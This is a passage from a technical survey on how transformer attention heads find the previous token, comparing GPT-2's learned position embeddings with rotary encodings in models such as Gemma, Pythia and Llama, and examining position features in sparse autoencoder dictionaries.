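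Leave the axis aside and put the positions on a circle, $p_i = (\cos\omega i, \sin\omega i)$, where $\omega$ is the angle between neighbours. If $M$ is a rotation by $\omega$ scaled by an amplitude $A$, then

$$p_i^\top M p_j = A\cos(\omega(\Delta - 1))$$

The score depends only on the offset, and it peaks at the previous token. For a look-back-two head, $M$ would rotate by $2\omega$.

The peak, however, is very flat. With a period of 512 tokens, $\omega = 2\pi/512 \approx 0.0123$, and the cosine falls from 1 at one token back to 0.99992 at two back. For the previous token to score 4 points higher than the token before it, and so get about 55 times the attention weight, $A$ would have to be about 53,000. Kamoda and colleagues plot a position–position term that spans about 40 points in one head of GPT-2's first layer. A cosine with that span has an amplitude of only 20, which gives a gap of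 0.0015 points between one and two tokens back.

Larger vectors alone are thus an unrealistic remedy. The head could also use faster components, or it could use the side of the wave instead of its peak:

| Component | Gap between one back and two back, for $A = 1$ | Amplitude needed for a 4-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, period 512 | 0.000075 | 53,000 |
| Peak, period 64 | 0.0048 | 830 |
| Peak, period 8 | 0.29 | 14 |
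| Slope, period 512 | 0.0123 | 330 |

A component with a period of 8 tokens needs little amplitude, but it peaks again at offsets 9, 17 and so on, so the head needs slower components to distinguish these from offset 1. The tenth of the variance outside the three main dimensions could include some fast components.

The slope method relies on the causal mask. If $M$ turns the query's position vector by a quarter circle, the score becomes $-A\sin(\omega\Delta)$, which rises steadily toward later keys near the query. The rise per token is about 160 times the gap at the peak. The mask removes all keys after the query, so the current token scores highest, and the head needs some other way to exclude it.

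### A peak in a two-layer model

*The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* illustrates the peak method with a small two-layer transformer that has attention heads but no per-token networks. The post compares the scores of two first-layer heads on random tokens when the input contains only the position embeddings, only the token embeddings, or both.

For a query at position 8, the previous-token head's position-only scores were highest at position 7. Positions 6 and 8 had the next highest scores, which were roughly equal, as they would be on a cosine centred on offset 1. After the softmax, these scores alone put essentially all the attention on position 7. With the token embeddings included, most of the attention went to position 7 and the start-of-text marker, and positions 6 and 8 got about 0.07 each. Normalisation probably causes part of this blurring, because adding a token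 embedding lengthens the vector and so shrinks its positional share.

The look-back-two head has a broader peak. With position alone, its attention weight was 0.59 at two tokens back, 0.28 at one back and about 0.10 at three back. In log terms, the score is 0.7 lower at one token back than at two, and 1.8 lower at three back, so a smooth curve through these scores peaks at an offset of about 1.8. On a circle with GPT-2's 512-token period, a curve this sharp would need an amplitude of about 17,000, so the head very likely uses components with shorter periods. With real token embeddings added, its attention is roughly a weighted average over the last five tokens.

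The rule fails at the start of the text. At position 1, the position embeddings alone do not make the previous-token head attend to position 0, whose vector lies off the helix. The model's induction head also fails when the earlier copy of the current token is at position 0. It gives the token after that copy a probability of about 0.000007, compared with 0.055 normally. The two failures may have different causes, since the model always saw a start marker at position 0 in training.

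### A slope in GPT-2

In 69 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the previous token gets more attention on average than the token at any other offset. Few of these heads concentrate sharply on the previous token. Head L3H3 (layer 3, head 3, counting from zero) gives it about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined, and L4H11 gives it about a hundred times as much.

The main previous-token heads do not depend on the exact position embeddings. Replacing each run of ten position vectors with their average barely changes the attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11, and the model still copies text in the right order. The model's performance starts to break down only when the runs are 50 to 100 vectors long.

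The finer information comes from earlier layers. When the input is a single word repeated 1,024 times, any difference between the residual vectors is due to position. By layer 2 these differences form a second helix, which lies within about 10 degrees of the three-dimensional subspace of the first but has a different shape. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* describes a related change, in which the first layer's per-token network transforms the position vectors and later layers use the result. Swapping the transformed vectors of the first two positions cut attention to the first token to 6% of its usual level, while swapping the raw vectors left it at 99%.

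But that network cannot be the whole source of the fine order, because it processes each token separately and so cannot order ten tokens that share one position vector. In the averaging experiment, the order must have come through attention and the causal mask. A likely source is the early heads that spread their attention almost evenly over the preceding text, since their output changes slightly with each additional token.

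L2H2 applies the slope method to the second helix. Its scores rise toward later keys but dip sharply at the current token, because the head gives low scores to tokens that match the query. The previous token therefore gets the highest score. Five other early heads (L1H0, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7) have the same dip. In a phrase such as "had had", the previous token also matches the query, so its score falls too.

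L4H11 works differently. Its scores have a distinct peak at offset 1. Averaging the second helix in groups of ten just before L2H2 ruins that head's pattern, but the same averaging just before L4H11 does little harm. L4H11 therefore seems to combine signals that the six earlier heads have already written. Preventing every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers disrupts L4H11's pattern, even when the position embeddings are intact.

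These experiments don't establish what L4H11 matches. An early head could copy the word "cat" to "sat", and L4H11 could then match a key that contains "cat". Or the early head could copy the position of "cat", because GPT-2's position vectors also pass through the OV circuit. Adler and colleagues point out that in the first layer, position is the only reason a head's output for a given word varies. Blocking attention to the predecessor removes both signals, so it can't show which one L4H11 uses.

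L4H11 affects what the model writes. In one prompt, GPT-2 was repeating an earlier sequence of words and gave "turtle" a 99% probability of being the next word. Redirecting L4H11's attention so that "pirate" appeared to follow the current word, and doubling the head's output, raised the probability of "pirate" to 65%. Redirecting the attention alone changed little, presumably because later layers also get the previous token from the other heads.

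### Position and word fragments in the first layer

First-layer heads have no second helix to use, and in GPT-2 their positional preference is much vaguer. Kamoda and colleagues found that the position–position term adds a wave to the linear slope of the bias–position term. In head 7, both terms favour nearby tokens, and the wave almost disappears after the softmax. *Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* reports that in head 0, for a query at position 500, the wave favours keys near position 150 over the most recent ones by about 3 points, but the bias term favours the recent ones by more than 20. Over those 350 tokens, the bias term's preference averages only about 0.06 points per token, which is far too little to single out the previous token.

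Token content makes attention in these heads more precise than position alone would. GPT-2 splits many words into fragments, and Kamoda and colleagues examined which tokens the token–token term matches to each fragment. For "iens", the best match in head 7 among all 50,257 tokens is " sap", which completes "sapiens", and the second is "Al", which completes "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top matches include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". This regrouping of fragments into words and names is called detokenization. The matching fragment is usually one token back, so a head that combines a mild preference for recent tokens with a strong preference for the matching fragment will often attend to the previous token.

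Kamoda and colleagues tested how well each head's token–token score identifies pairs that are common in web text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored 0.88, head 11 scored 0.81 and head 6 scored 0.79. Head 1, a duplicate-token head, scored 0.40. *Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* had classed heads 3, 4, 6 and 7 as completing words, but found little structure in head 11.

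Kamoda and colleagues then compared the positional prediction with actual attention on web text for queries at position 500. Head 7's attention closely matched the prediction. Head 1 attended mostly to the current token, because its token–token scores range over about 150 points and outweigh its positional scores.

Normalisation mixes position and content only mildly. Gibson (2025) reports in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* that token vectors $t$ and position vectors $p$ are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.15, so the length of their sum is close to $\sqrt{\lVert t \rVert^2 + \lVert p \rVert^2}$. Beyond the first 100 or so positions, $\lVert p \rVert$ varies only moderately, so the length that normalisation divides by depends mainly on the token. Rare tokens tend to have longer vectors, so position should count for somewhat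 less at a rare word.

The first position is the exception because its vector has a far higher variance than the others. Its positional score is negative before normalisation. Normalisation divides the score by a large number, which brings it close to zero and makes it higher than the other keys' scores. Kamoda and colleagues liken this to an if–then rule that amplifies attention to the first token. For queries late in the text, the rising bias term can outweigh this effect.

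### What a list of features could show

Learned position embeddings are the easiest case for feature attribution because the position vector is fairly well separated from content, and features in a dictionary can in principle represent it. *Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* kept only the 60 most positional of the 768 coordinates in the position embeddings, and GPT-2's prediction error hardly changed. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* found about 50 position features in a dictionary trained on GPT-2's input vectors.

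With such features, the score of a head that uses the peak method would break down into readable pairs, such as "position 40" on the query side with "position 39" on the key side. L2H2 would be harder to interpret. Its list of pairs for the previous token would show a preference for late positions, and its list for the current token would add a penalty for matching the query. Neither list would contain a term for "one back", because that preference appears only when the analyst compares the scores of several keys and accounts for the causal mask.

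## Previous-token heads in models with rotary position encoding

A rotary model has no position vectors, so a head in its first layer can't match "position 40" with "position 39" as a GPT-2 head could. It can still single out the previous token, even if its query and its key are the same at every token. The construction comes from *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*

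Take a single rotating pair of dimensions that turns by an angle $\theta$ per token. Let every key be the same arrow, and let every query be that arrow turned back by $\theta$. If the key's arrow starts at angle $\alpha$, the rotation moves the query at position $i$ to $\alpha - \theta + i\theta$, which equals $\alpha + (i-1)\theta$. The key at position $i - 1$ ends up at exactly the same angle. The score is therefore highest one token back:

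$$s_{ij} = A\cos(\theta(\Delta - 1))$$

where $A$ is the product of the two arrows' lengths.

GPT-2's peak method has the same formula, but its main circle turns so little per token that it would need an amplitude of 53,000 to score the previous token 4 points above its neighbours. The fastest rotary pair turns 1 radian per token and needs an amplitude of only about 9, because its cosine falls from 1 at offset 1 to 0.54 at offsets 0 and 2.

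The disadvantage of a fast pair is that it soon repeats itself. The cosine is back up to 0.96 at offset 7 and reaches 0.9998 at offset 45. *WavePrune* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this position aliasing. The later peaks never quite reach the first, because no whole number of radians equals a whole number of turns. Barbero and colleagues use this to prove that one pair is enough in principle, since a large enough amplitude will make the attention as sharp as desired over any fixed length of text. But a 4-point lead over offset 45 would require an amplitude of about 25,000.

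Combining several pairs is much more efficient. Google's Gemma 7B has 128 pairs per head, and each turns about 7% more slowly than the one before. If the ten fastest all follow the construction with equal lengths, their contributions all peak at offset 1 and largely cancel at the false peaks.

| Offset | Fastest pair alone | Average of the ten fastest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
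| 2 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.20 |
| 45 | 0.9998 | 0.06 |

The slower pairs make the peak less sharp, so a 4-point lead over the neighbouring positions takes a total amplitude of about 15 instead of 9. Turning the query back by two steps would make the head attend to the token two positions back. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any offset, some key puts the peak at that offset.

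A single attention head with no position encoding can't always give most of its attention to the previous token. Suppose that a text consists of a start marker followed by "had had". In the first layer, the two copies of "had" have identical keys, so the second copy can't give more than half of its attention to either one. Rotary encoding turns the two keys by different angles, so they can receive different amounts of attention. The proof does not cover later layers, where the causal mask may already have made the two copies different.

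### The construction in trained models

Barbero and colleagues looked for this construction in Gemma 7B. They measured the length of each pair's arrow in the queries and keys, because it limits how much the pair can add to a score. Over ten Shakespeare quotations, most of the length was in the slow pairs, though the first and last layers also made some use of fast pairs. Among the 16 heads in the first layer, heads 5 and 8 stood out for their use of fast pairs. Head 8 is a previous-token head, and head 5 attends to the current token.

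Barbero and colleagues then compared each score with the maximum possible for vectors of those lengths, which occurs when the rotated query and key point the same way. In head 5, the current token's score was 70% to 81% of this maximum. In head 8, the previous token's score was only 18% to 45% of it. They describe the learned solution as strikingly similar to their construction, though this fits head 5 better than head 8. They suggest that head 8 is further from the maximum because it has to learn the extra turn. Its approximate alignment is still enough to pick out the previous token. At all seven positions they list, the previous token scored at least 10 points more than the current one, which makes its attention weight tens of thousands of times larger.

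The purpose of head 5 is unclear, since the residual stream already carries each token's own information forward. Barbero and colleagues found similar heads in the last layers of Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and suggest they could be an accident of training.

The construction needs nearly constant queries and keys, even though the residual vectors they are computed from vary a great deal. Cheng and colleagues examined why the queries and keys vary so little in heads that attend at a fixed offset below 5. In the first layers of Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, all token embeddings share a component along one direction, and the query and key weights amplify that component far more than the rest. In Qwen2.5-7B, the heads have large constant biases that outweigh the token's contribution. Breaking down such a Qwen head's attention score by feature pairs would therefore attribute most of it to the bias terms.

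The angles between the constant query and the constant key in each pair determine which offset the head prefers. *TriAttention* describes some heads whose curves peak close to the query and others that favour distant tokens. Cheng and colleagues stopped the rotation in six pairs at a time to find out which pairs matter most. Attention at the preferred offset fell most when the six came from the fastest-rotating third and least when they came from the slowest third.

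### A head that needs both position and content

Gemma 7B's apostrophe head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, as at the "m" in "I'm", and otherwise to the start-of-text marker. Barbero and colleagues report attention scores of about 7 for an apostrophe one token back, about 2 for the start marker, and between 0 and −12 for everything else. An apostrophe one token back therefore gets about 150 times the attention weight of the start marker.

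The fast pairs in this head pick out the offset. The attention to the start marker comes largely from one slow pair, which turns by about 0.0002 radians per token. Its queries are close to (−4.1, 11.3), the keys of ordinary tokens are close to (11.2, −3.5), and the start marker's key is close to (−2.5, 1.3). The dot product is −85.5 for an ordinary token and 24.9 for the start marker. Dividing by 16, the square root of the head's dimension, gives −5.3 and 1.6 points, so this pair could supply most of the start marker's score. If the pair also lowers an apostrophe's score by 5.3 points, the remaining pairs have to add about 12 points for that score to reach 7.

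The slow pair works at any distance within Gemma's context of about 8,000 tokens, because it turns only about a quarter of a circle over that length. By the numbers above, its contribution to the start marker's score would turn negative at about 11,000 tokens. Barbero and colleagues prove more generally that a head with a single rotating pair can't attend reliably to particular content in a long enough text, because the rotation eventually reverses the sign of any match.

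### Signs of rotation in the weights

Li tested whether a model's position scheme leaves a recognisable mark on the weights of its previous-token heads. The test uses the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the QK matrix $M$. If $M$ is symmetric, swapping the query's vector with the key's leaves the score unchanged, and all the eigenvalues are real. Matching two copies of a word works this way. If $M$ turns one vector before comparing it with the other, the eigenvalues have imaginary parts. Li's measure is their share of the total:

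$$D = \frac{\sum |\mathrm{Im}\,\lambda|}{\sum |\lambda|}$$

$D$ is 0 for a symmetric matrix and $|\sin\omega|$ for a rotation by $\omega$ in a plane. For random query and key weights it is about 0.61.

Li ranked the heads of seven models by $D$ and located the five strongest previous-token heads of each model in the ranking.

| Model | Position scheme | Median rank of the five heads (0 = lowest D, 1 = highest) |
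|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | learned | 0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned | 0.23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 0.26 |
| Pythia-410m | rotary, on a quarter of the dimensions | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | rotary, on a quarter of the dimensions | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | rotary | 0.79 |

The rotary models do not overlap with the others, and this also holds when Li uses the top one, three or ten heads. Seven models would separate this cleanly by chance once in 35 times, so the evidence is about as strong as seven models can provide. Only one of the seven uses ALiBi, and only one applies the rotation to all dimensions.

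The low ranks under learned positions are consistent with the geometry of GPT-2's helix. A head that uses the peak method on the main circle rotates position vectors only slightly, which gives a $D$ of about 0.01. Its matrix is almost symmetric, like that of a head that matches content. A component that rotates faster would give a higher $D$.

BLOOM's low rank is harder to explain. Li suggests that ALiBi supplies position outside the QK matrix, so the matrix needs no positional structure. But a previous-token head with ALiBi still needs its QK matrix to rule out the current token. The matrix might do this by penalizing tokens that match the query, as in GPT-2's head L2H2, and a symmetric matrix could provide that penalty.

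In the rotary models, the previous-token heads rank high mainly because the $D$ of other heads has moved away from the random value. The previous-token heads still have a $D$ near 0.61, while the median head's is between 0.40 and 0.45.

A second measure, the sine share, is based directly on the rotation. In the rotary score, each pair's cosine term has the same value one token back as one token ahead, so only its sine term distinguishes the two directions. Li used the weights alone to compute the sine share, which is the fraction of each head's rotating part that belongs to the sine terms. It correlates with previous-token attention at 0.53 in Pythia-410m, 0.42 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.50 in Llama-3-8B. This is more direct evidence than Bento's results for $\rho$ that a rotary model's weights can be used to identify its positional heads, though correlations of this size mean that the method would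 misidentify many heads.

Li used the sine share, together with the speeds of the pairs, to explain why $D$ predicts previous-token heads better than a simpler measure of asymmetry. These rotary measures accounted for 61% of $D$'s advantage in Pythia-410m and 38% in Pythia-1.4B. As a control, Li shuffled the rotating dimensions so that the pairs had the wrong dimensions and speeds. The shuffled measures still accounted for 31% to 38% of the advantage on average, and in Pythia-1.4B the true pairing was not significantly better. Much of the relationship may therefore come from how heavily a head uses the rotating dimensions, not from the angles it has learned. In another control, on models with learned positions, made-up rotary pairs showed no correlation with previous-token attention.

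### Removing the sine part

Li's ablation is stronger evidence because it changes the heads instead of correlating their properties. The worked example shows what to expect. For a pair that turns 1 radian per token,

$$\cos(\Delta - 1) = 0.54\cos\Delta + 0.84\sin\Delta$$

Without the sine part, the values at offsets 0, 1 and 2 are 0.54, 0.29 and −0.22, so the pair now favours the current token.

Li removed the sine part from each head in the three rotary models, one head at a time, and measured the loss on repeated random sequences. Predicting the repeats requires induction heads, which depend on previous-token heads. In each model, the head with the largest effect was one of the two strongest previous-token heads. Removing that head's sine part raised the loss from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410m, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B, and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, it was the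 second strongest head, in the middle of the model. The strongest is in the first layer, which Li considers too early to supply the induction heads.

More than 90% of the heads in each model changed the loss by less than 0.01. Removing the sine part from other strong previous-token heads had almost no effect either, perhaps because several heads do the same job.

The ablation shows that these trained heads depend on the sine part, but not whether a model could have learned a previous-token head without it.

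### How the heads form, and whether they need rotation

Li followed two models, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, through 22 saved checkpoints each. For the first half-billion training tokens, every head looked random by these measures. The main previous-token head then formed quickly. Between training steps 512 and 1,000, its average attention to the previous token rose from 0.37 to 0.95 in both models, and its sine share went from among the lowest in the model to the top tenth. The checkpoints are too far apart to show which change came first.

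Most of the difference between this head and the others developed later. As training continued to 300 billion tokens, the median $D$ fell from 0.61 to 0.40 in one model and 0.45 in the other, while the previous-token heads kept their high values. Before the head formed, nothing in its weights reliably identified it as the future previous-token head.

To test whether the rotational structure is necessary, Li trained small two-layer models with penalties on parts of it. One penalty forced $M$ to be symmetric. The other, used only in rotary models, removed the sine part. Each training sequence had a new random rule for which token usually followed which, so the model had to look up what had followed the current token earlier in the sequence. Li trained each version five times and recorded when the induction ability appeared.

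| Position scheme | Constraint | Average steps until induction |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | none | 600 |
| Learned | symmetric M | 1,740 |
| Rotary | none | 940 |
| Rotary | symmetric M | about 1,560 |
| Rotary | no sine part | about 1,300 |

Every constrained model eventually performed as well as the unconstrained ones and had strong previous-token heads, so in each model the heads had formed in another way.

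Without the sine part, a rotary head can still peak at offset 1 by combining cosines with opposite signs. For example, $\cos(\Delta/2) - 0.3\cos\Delta$ is 0.70, 0.72 and 0.67 at offsets 0, 1 and 2. This curve has an equal peak one token ahead, but the causal mask blocks attention to that position. The peak at offset 1 is shallow, so the head needs larger amplitudes.

A symmetric $M$ directly constrains a rotary head's scores only at offset 0, where every sine is zero. In models with a symmetric $M$, the previous-token head had a sine share of 0.52, and its scores varied with the offset just as in the unconstrained models. An analyst who looked only at the ordinary QK matrix would miss the sine terms that make the head attend backward.

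The symmetric constraint slowed training most with learned positions, where training took 2.9 times as long. Li had not predicted this, and it seems hard to square with the comparison of the seven models. The unconstrained small models used an asymmetric match between position vectors, but the strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo are nearly symmetric. Li points out that the large models trained on about a thousand times as much data, which may have given them time to reach the slower solution. Experiments on larger models would have to confirm this explanation.

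### Fast pairs for nearby tokens, slow pairs for distant ones

Barbero and colleagues concluded from their study of Gemma that fast pairs mainly serve position and slow pairs mainly serve content. Urrutia and colleagues later found the same division in Gemma 2 2B. If slow pairs serve content, rotating them is at best unnecessary. Barbero and colleagues therefore proposed p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction $p$ of the pairs, so that a match in the unrotated pairs counts equally at any distance.

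They trained models with 2 billion parameters from scratch to test it. Rotating only the fastest three quarters of the pairs lowered perplexity from 4.463 to 4.441 on Wikipedia and from 6.443 to 6.442 on a set of instructions. These gains are very small, but they suggest that the slowest pairs don't need to be rotated. With no rotation at all, perplexity rose to 4.859 and 6.643.

The reverse experiment gives less support to the idea that position depends on the fastest pairs. When Barbero and colleagues stopped the rotation of the fastest quarter, perplexity was 4.459 on Wikipedia, slightly better than with full rotation, and 6.468 on the instructions, slightly worse. The fastest pair still rotating in this model turns only 0.1 radians per token. The model may have formed its previous-token heads in some other way, as Li's constrained models did, but perplexity alone can't show how.

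Google has since adopted p-RoPE in Gemma 4. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), only a quarter of the pairs rotate in the global layers, which attend to the whole text. The local layers, which attend only to a window of recent tokens, use ordinary RoPE, and most versions have five of them for each global layer. When Barbero and colleagues rotated only a quarter of the pairs throughout a model, perplexity on Wikipedia rose to 4.530. Gemma 4 probably works with so little rotation in its global layers because the local layers handle most of the precise positional information.

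Du and colleagues tested whether fast pairs are useful for distant tokens by dropping each pair's contribution beyond its first full turn. For the fastest pair, this removes the false peak at offset 7. Without further tuning, the change improved results on a long-text benchmark for four of five models. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 35.7 to 40.0.

In *HiSA*, Borbely, Salzmann and Verscheure (2026) use a stricter limit and drop a pair once it has turned by 90 degrees. In their models, the fastest pair contributes only at offsets 0 and 1, which is enough to distinguish the previous token from the current one. The slowest pair reaches back about 11,800 tokens. They trained models from scratch with a context of 4,096 tokens and computed only 29% of the usual products between queries and keys. The loss still fell from 2.906 to 2.880 with 135 million parameters, and from 2.587 to 2.575 with 360 million.

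Dropping pairs also shrinks the scores of distant tokens, which might have explained the improvement. Borbely and colleagues trained a version that rescaled the scores to compensate, and its loss was just as low, at 2.879. The effect on copying was less stable. When the models had to repeat a passage from 2,560 tokens earlier, accuracy was 60% with ordinary attention, 77% with HiSA and 33% with the rescaled version.

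Ordinary models seem to learn a similar restriction. Borbely and colleagues measured how much each pair changed a head's output at each distance, then repeated the measurement with keys from an unrelated document at the same positions. A pair is suppressed at a given distance if it changes the output less with the true key than with an unrelated one. In SmolLM-135M, which was trained on about 600 billion tokens, the fast pairs were suppressed in 87% to 95% of the layer-distance combinations where they had turned by more than 180 degrees. The first layer showed no suppression at any distance.

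These results support the claim that fast pairs are useful mainly at short range, but the experiments don't test whether slow pairs carry content. HiSA's benefit also may not extend to current models, which often use slower rotations. At a context of 2,048 tokens, HiSA lowered the loss by 0.035 with the standard rotation speeds, but by only 0.009 when Borbely and colleagues used Llama 3's slower speeds and kept the same cutoff distances. The smaller reduction is about the size of the variation between training runs.

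## Position features in sparse dictionaries, with learned and with rotary encodings

A feature-based explanation of attention can include position only if the dictionary has position features. A dictionary learns features that help reconstruct its training vectors, so position features should appear where those vectors vary with position. In GPT-2, the vectors vary with position from the input onward. In a rotary model, the input vectors do not vary with position, but dictionaries for later layers can still contain position features.

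### Position features at GPT-2's input

The GPT-2 small dictionary mentioned earlier, with about 50 position features, is a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features, trained on texts of 128 tokens. Each input vector is the sum of one token vector and one position vector, so the researchers who examined the dictionary in 2024 could generate all possible inputs and check what each feature responds to. They averaged a feature's activity over all tokens at each position and scored the feature by its highest average.

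Almost every feature responded to either tokens or positions, but not both. A typical position feature fired across a range of neighbouring positions, and its activation hardly varied with the token. Only the first few positions had dedicated features, and features for early positions also fired more strongly.

The ranges follow from the helix. A sparse autoencoder takes the dot product of its input with a direction and sets the result to zero below a threshold $b$. If positions lie on a circle with a period of 512 tokens, a feature that points at position $c$ has the activity

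$$f(i) = \max(0,\ \cos(\omega(i - c)) - b), \qquad \omega = 2\pi/512$$

With $b = 0.99$, this feature is active at $c$ and at the 11 positions on each side. To be active only at $c$, it would need a threshold above 0.9999. The real features were roughly sine waves over positions, with only one crest above the threshold within the 128 training positions.

Beyond position 128, the dictionary's reconstruction error was worse than that of a random vector of similar length. Position features fired as if the tokens were much earlier in the text. Content features misfired too, including one for arrows such as "->" that fired on "leep". The dictionary had not been trained on the later position vectors, so it reconstructed them from the features it had learned. Dictionaries for Pythia, which uses rotary encoding, don't seem to have this problem.

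### Dictionaries for queries and keys

Researchers can also train dictionaries on a single head's queries and keys, as *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* did for a previous-token head in a two-layer attention-only model. With 256 features and texts of 128 tokens, nearly every feature represented a single position. For most features, the 2,000 strongest activations among 500,000 tokens all came from the same position. The query feature for position 40 matched the key feature for position 39 most strongly, so this head is close to a lookup table that maps each position to the one before it. The attention pattern rebuilt from these features was accurate enough for the model's induction head to work.

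About ten features responded to tokens instead of positions. One key feature fired on word beginnings such as "qu" and "scr", and its best match among the query features fired on endings such as "ist" and "er". So the head also joins word fragments, as some heads in GPT-2's first layer do.

The position features for L4H11, the strong previous-token head in GPT-2 small, were less precise. Each covered 10 to 20 positions, and no dictionary size between 128 and 16,384 features gave narrower ones. Even so, the queries and keys rebuilt from these features reproduced the head's attention pattern very well. Overlapping features can do this because the relative strengths of a feature centred on position 40 and one centred on position 50 distinguish position 43 from 44. Part of the signal may also be content that earlier heads copied forward. In either case, labelling both the query and key features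 "around position 40" would not explain why the head attends exactly one token back.

A position feature in a head's keys may also have no effect on its attention. The LessWrong post *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* reports that ordinary dictionaries for queries and keys needed about 16,000 features to reproduce attention patterns well. It presents this as evidence that much of the variation in queries and keys comes from the residual stream and does not affect attention.

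### How a rotary model can work out absolute position

At the input of a rotary model, the word "cat" has the same vector at position 5 and at position 500, so any dictionary for that layer assigns both the same features. Attention can make the vectors differ in later layers, because the rotation affects how much a head copies from each token and the causal mask determines which tokens it can copy from.

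The mask alone can carry some information, as in the earlier example of a marker that fades with distance. Without a mask or a position encoding, shuffling the other tokens would leave the output at a given token unchanged. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that causal attention breaks this symmetry. The mask also adds absolute position to a rotary head whose scores depend only on the offset. If the score is $g(\Delta)$ and positions count from zero, the attention weight is

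$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{g(i-j)}}{\sum_{d=0}^{i} e^{g(d)}}$$

With rotary encodings, the numerator of the attention softmax depends on the offset between tokens, but the denominator gains a term with each new token, so the weights also depend on absolute position, most noticeably near the start of a text.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) compared a model that had only the mask with models that also had a rotary or sine-wave position encoding. When the training data favoured certain positions, the models with an encoding learned preferences for both ends of the sequence, while the model with only the mask learned a preference for the beginning. The paper concludes that the mask creates a bias toward early positions but does not act as a full position encoding.

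A rotary model can also measure position from a fixed landmark. The offset between a token and the start-of-text marker is the token's absolute position, so any head whose score for the marker varies with distance can use that position. *Rotary Masked Autoencoders are Versatile Learners* (2025) makes this argument for models with a learned marker token, and finds that position stays purely relative without the marker. A line break or a full stop could serve as a landmark in the same way, giving a token's place in its line or sentence.

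In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured how much absolute position affects attention scores in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They first predicted each head's scores from only the offset between query and key, with a separate parameter for every offset, and then added the absolute positions of both as predictors. In Llama-3.2-3B, this addition raised the explained share of variance by 30 percentage points for the first five query positions, by 8 points for the next seven, and by less than 2 points after the 25th.

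Ruscio and colleagues then ran the models without the causal mask. The average effect fell to 35% of its original size in Llama-3.2-3B, 12% in Mistral-7B and 9% in Qwen2.5-3B. They attribute the lost part of the effect to the growing sum in the softmax. However, they say they measured scores before the softmax, and the sum can't affect those scores within the same head. If so, the mask's contribution must have arrived through vectors that earlier layers wrote, where a dictionary could in principle find it. The models had also been trained with the mask, so removing it disturbs much more than position.

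Some of the remaining effect comes from the start marker. The first token can attend only to itself, so its residual vector is identical in every text that begins with the same token. In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, this vector is about 14 times as long as a typical one. Replacing the marker's embedding with another token's reduced the remaining effect by 40% at the first five positions. A dictionary feature for this vector would look like a "first position" feature, but it may represent the marker instead. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the marker to position 8 in Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, an attention sink formed there.

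They found no single direction that holds absolute position. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the direction that best predicts position lowered their measure by only 3%, whereas disabling 52 random heads lowered it by 17%. A dictionary for such a model is therefore unlikely to contain one feature that accounts for all of the model's use of absolute position.

### Finding the first word of an acronym

Models with learned position embeddings can use the mask too. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, studied prompts with invented names, such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which GPT-2 small completes with "WVZ". Eight heads were enough to preserve this ability. Four of them, the letter mover heads, attend to the capital letter of the relevant word and copy it. The first letter of the acronym has no letter before it to guide the heads, so they need some signal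 of which word comes first.

Swapping the position embeddings of the first and third capitals barely changed the letter movers' attention. García-Carrasco and colleagues suspected that the position signal was each capital's attention to the start marker, which generally falls as the text goes on. They swapped the two capitals' attention weights on the marker in the heads where this attention mattered. Combined with the embedding swap, this made the main letter mover attend more to the third word than to the first when predicting the first letter. Most of the change came from swapping the attention weights.

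The embedding swap was a weak test, because the two capitals are only four tokens apart and GPT-2 gives nearby positions similar vectors. Swapping the marker weights of adjacent words also had little effect, perhaps because those weights are too similar. Still, the result shows that a list of GPT-2's input-layer position features could miss the position signal a later head uses, which in this case is how much of the start marker's information a token has picked up.

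### Position features in Gemma and in vision models

Dictionaries for trained rotary models contain position features. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense features in Gemma 2 2B, which are those active on more than 10% of tokens. They projected the residual vectors from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens onto each feature's direction and correlated the result with the distance from the start of the text, from the last newline and from the last full stop.

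Features that track position within a sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while features that track position within the whole text appeared throughout the model. One paragraph feature in layer 5 was unaffected by artificially inserted newlines. It must therefore depend on earlier computation that identifies where a paragraph really begins, not just on a count of tokens since the last newline.

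Sun and colleagues also tested whether dense features are an artefact of dictionary training. They removed the directions of the dense features from the vectors of layer 25 and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary learned very few dense features, which suggests that the original ones reflected something in the model. But few of the dense features that late in the model are positional, so the test provides little evidence about position features.

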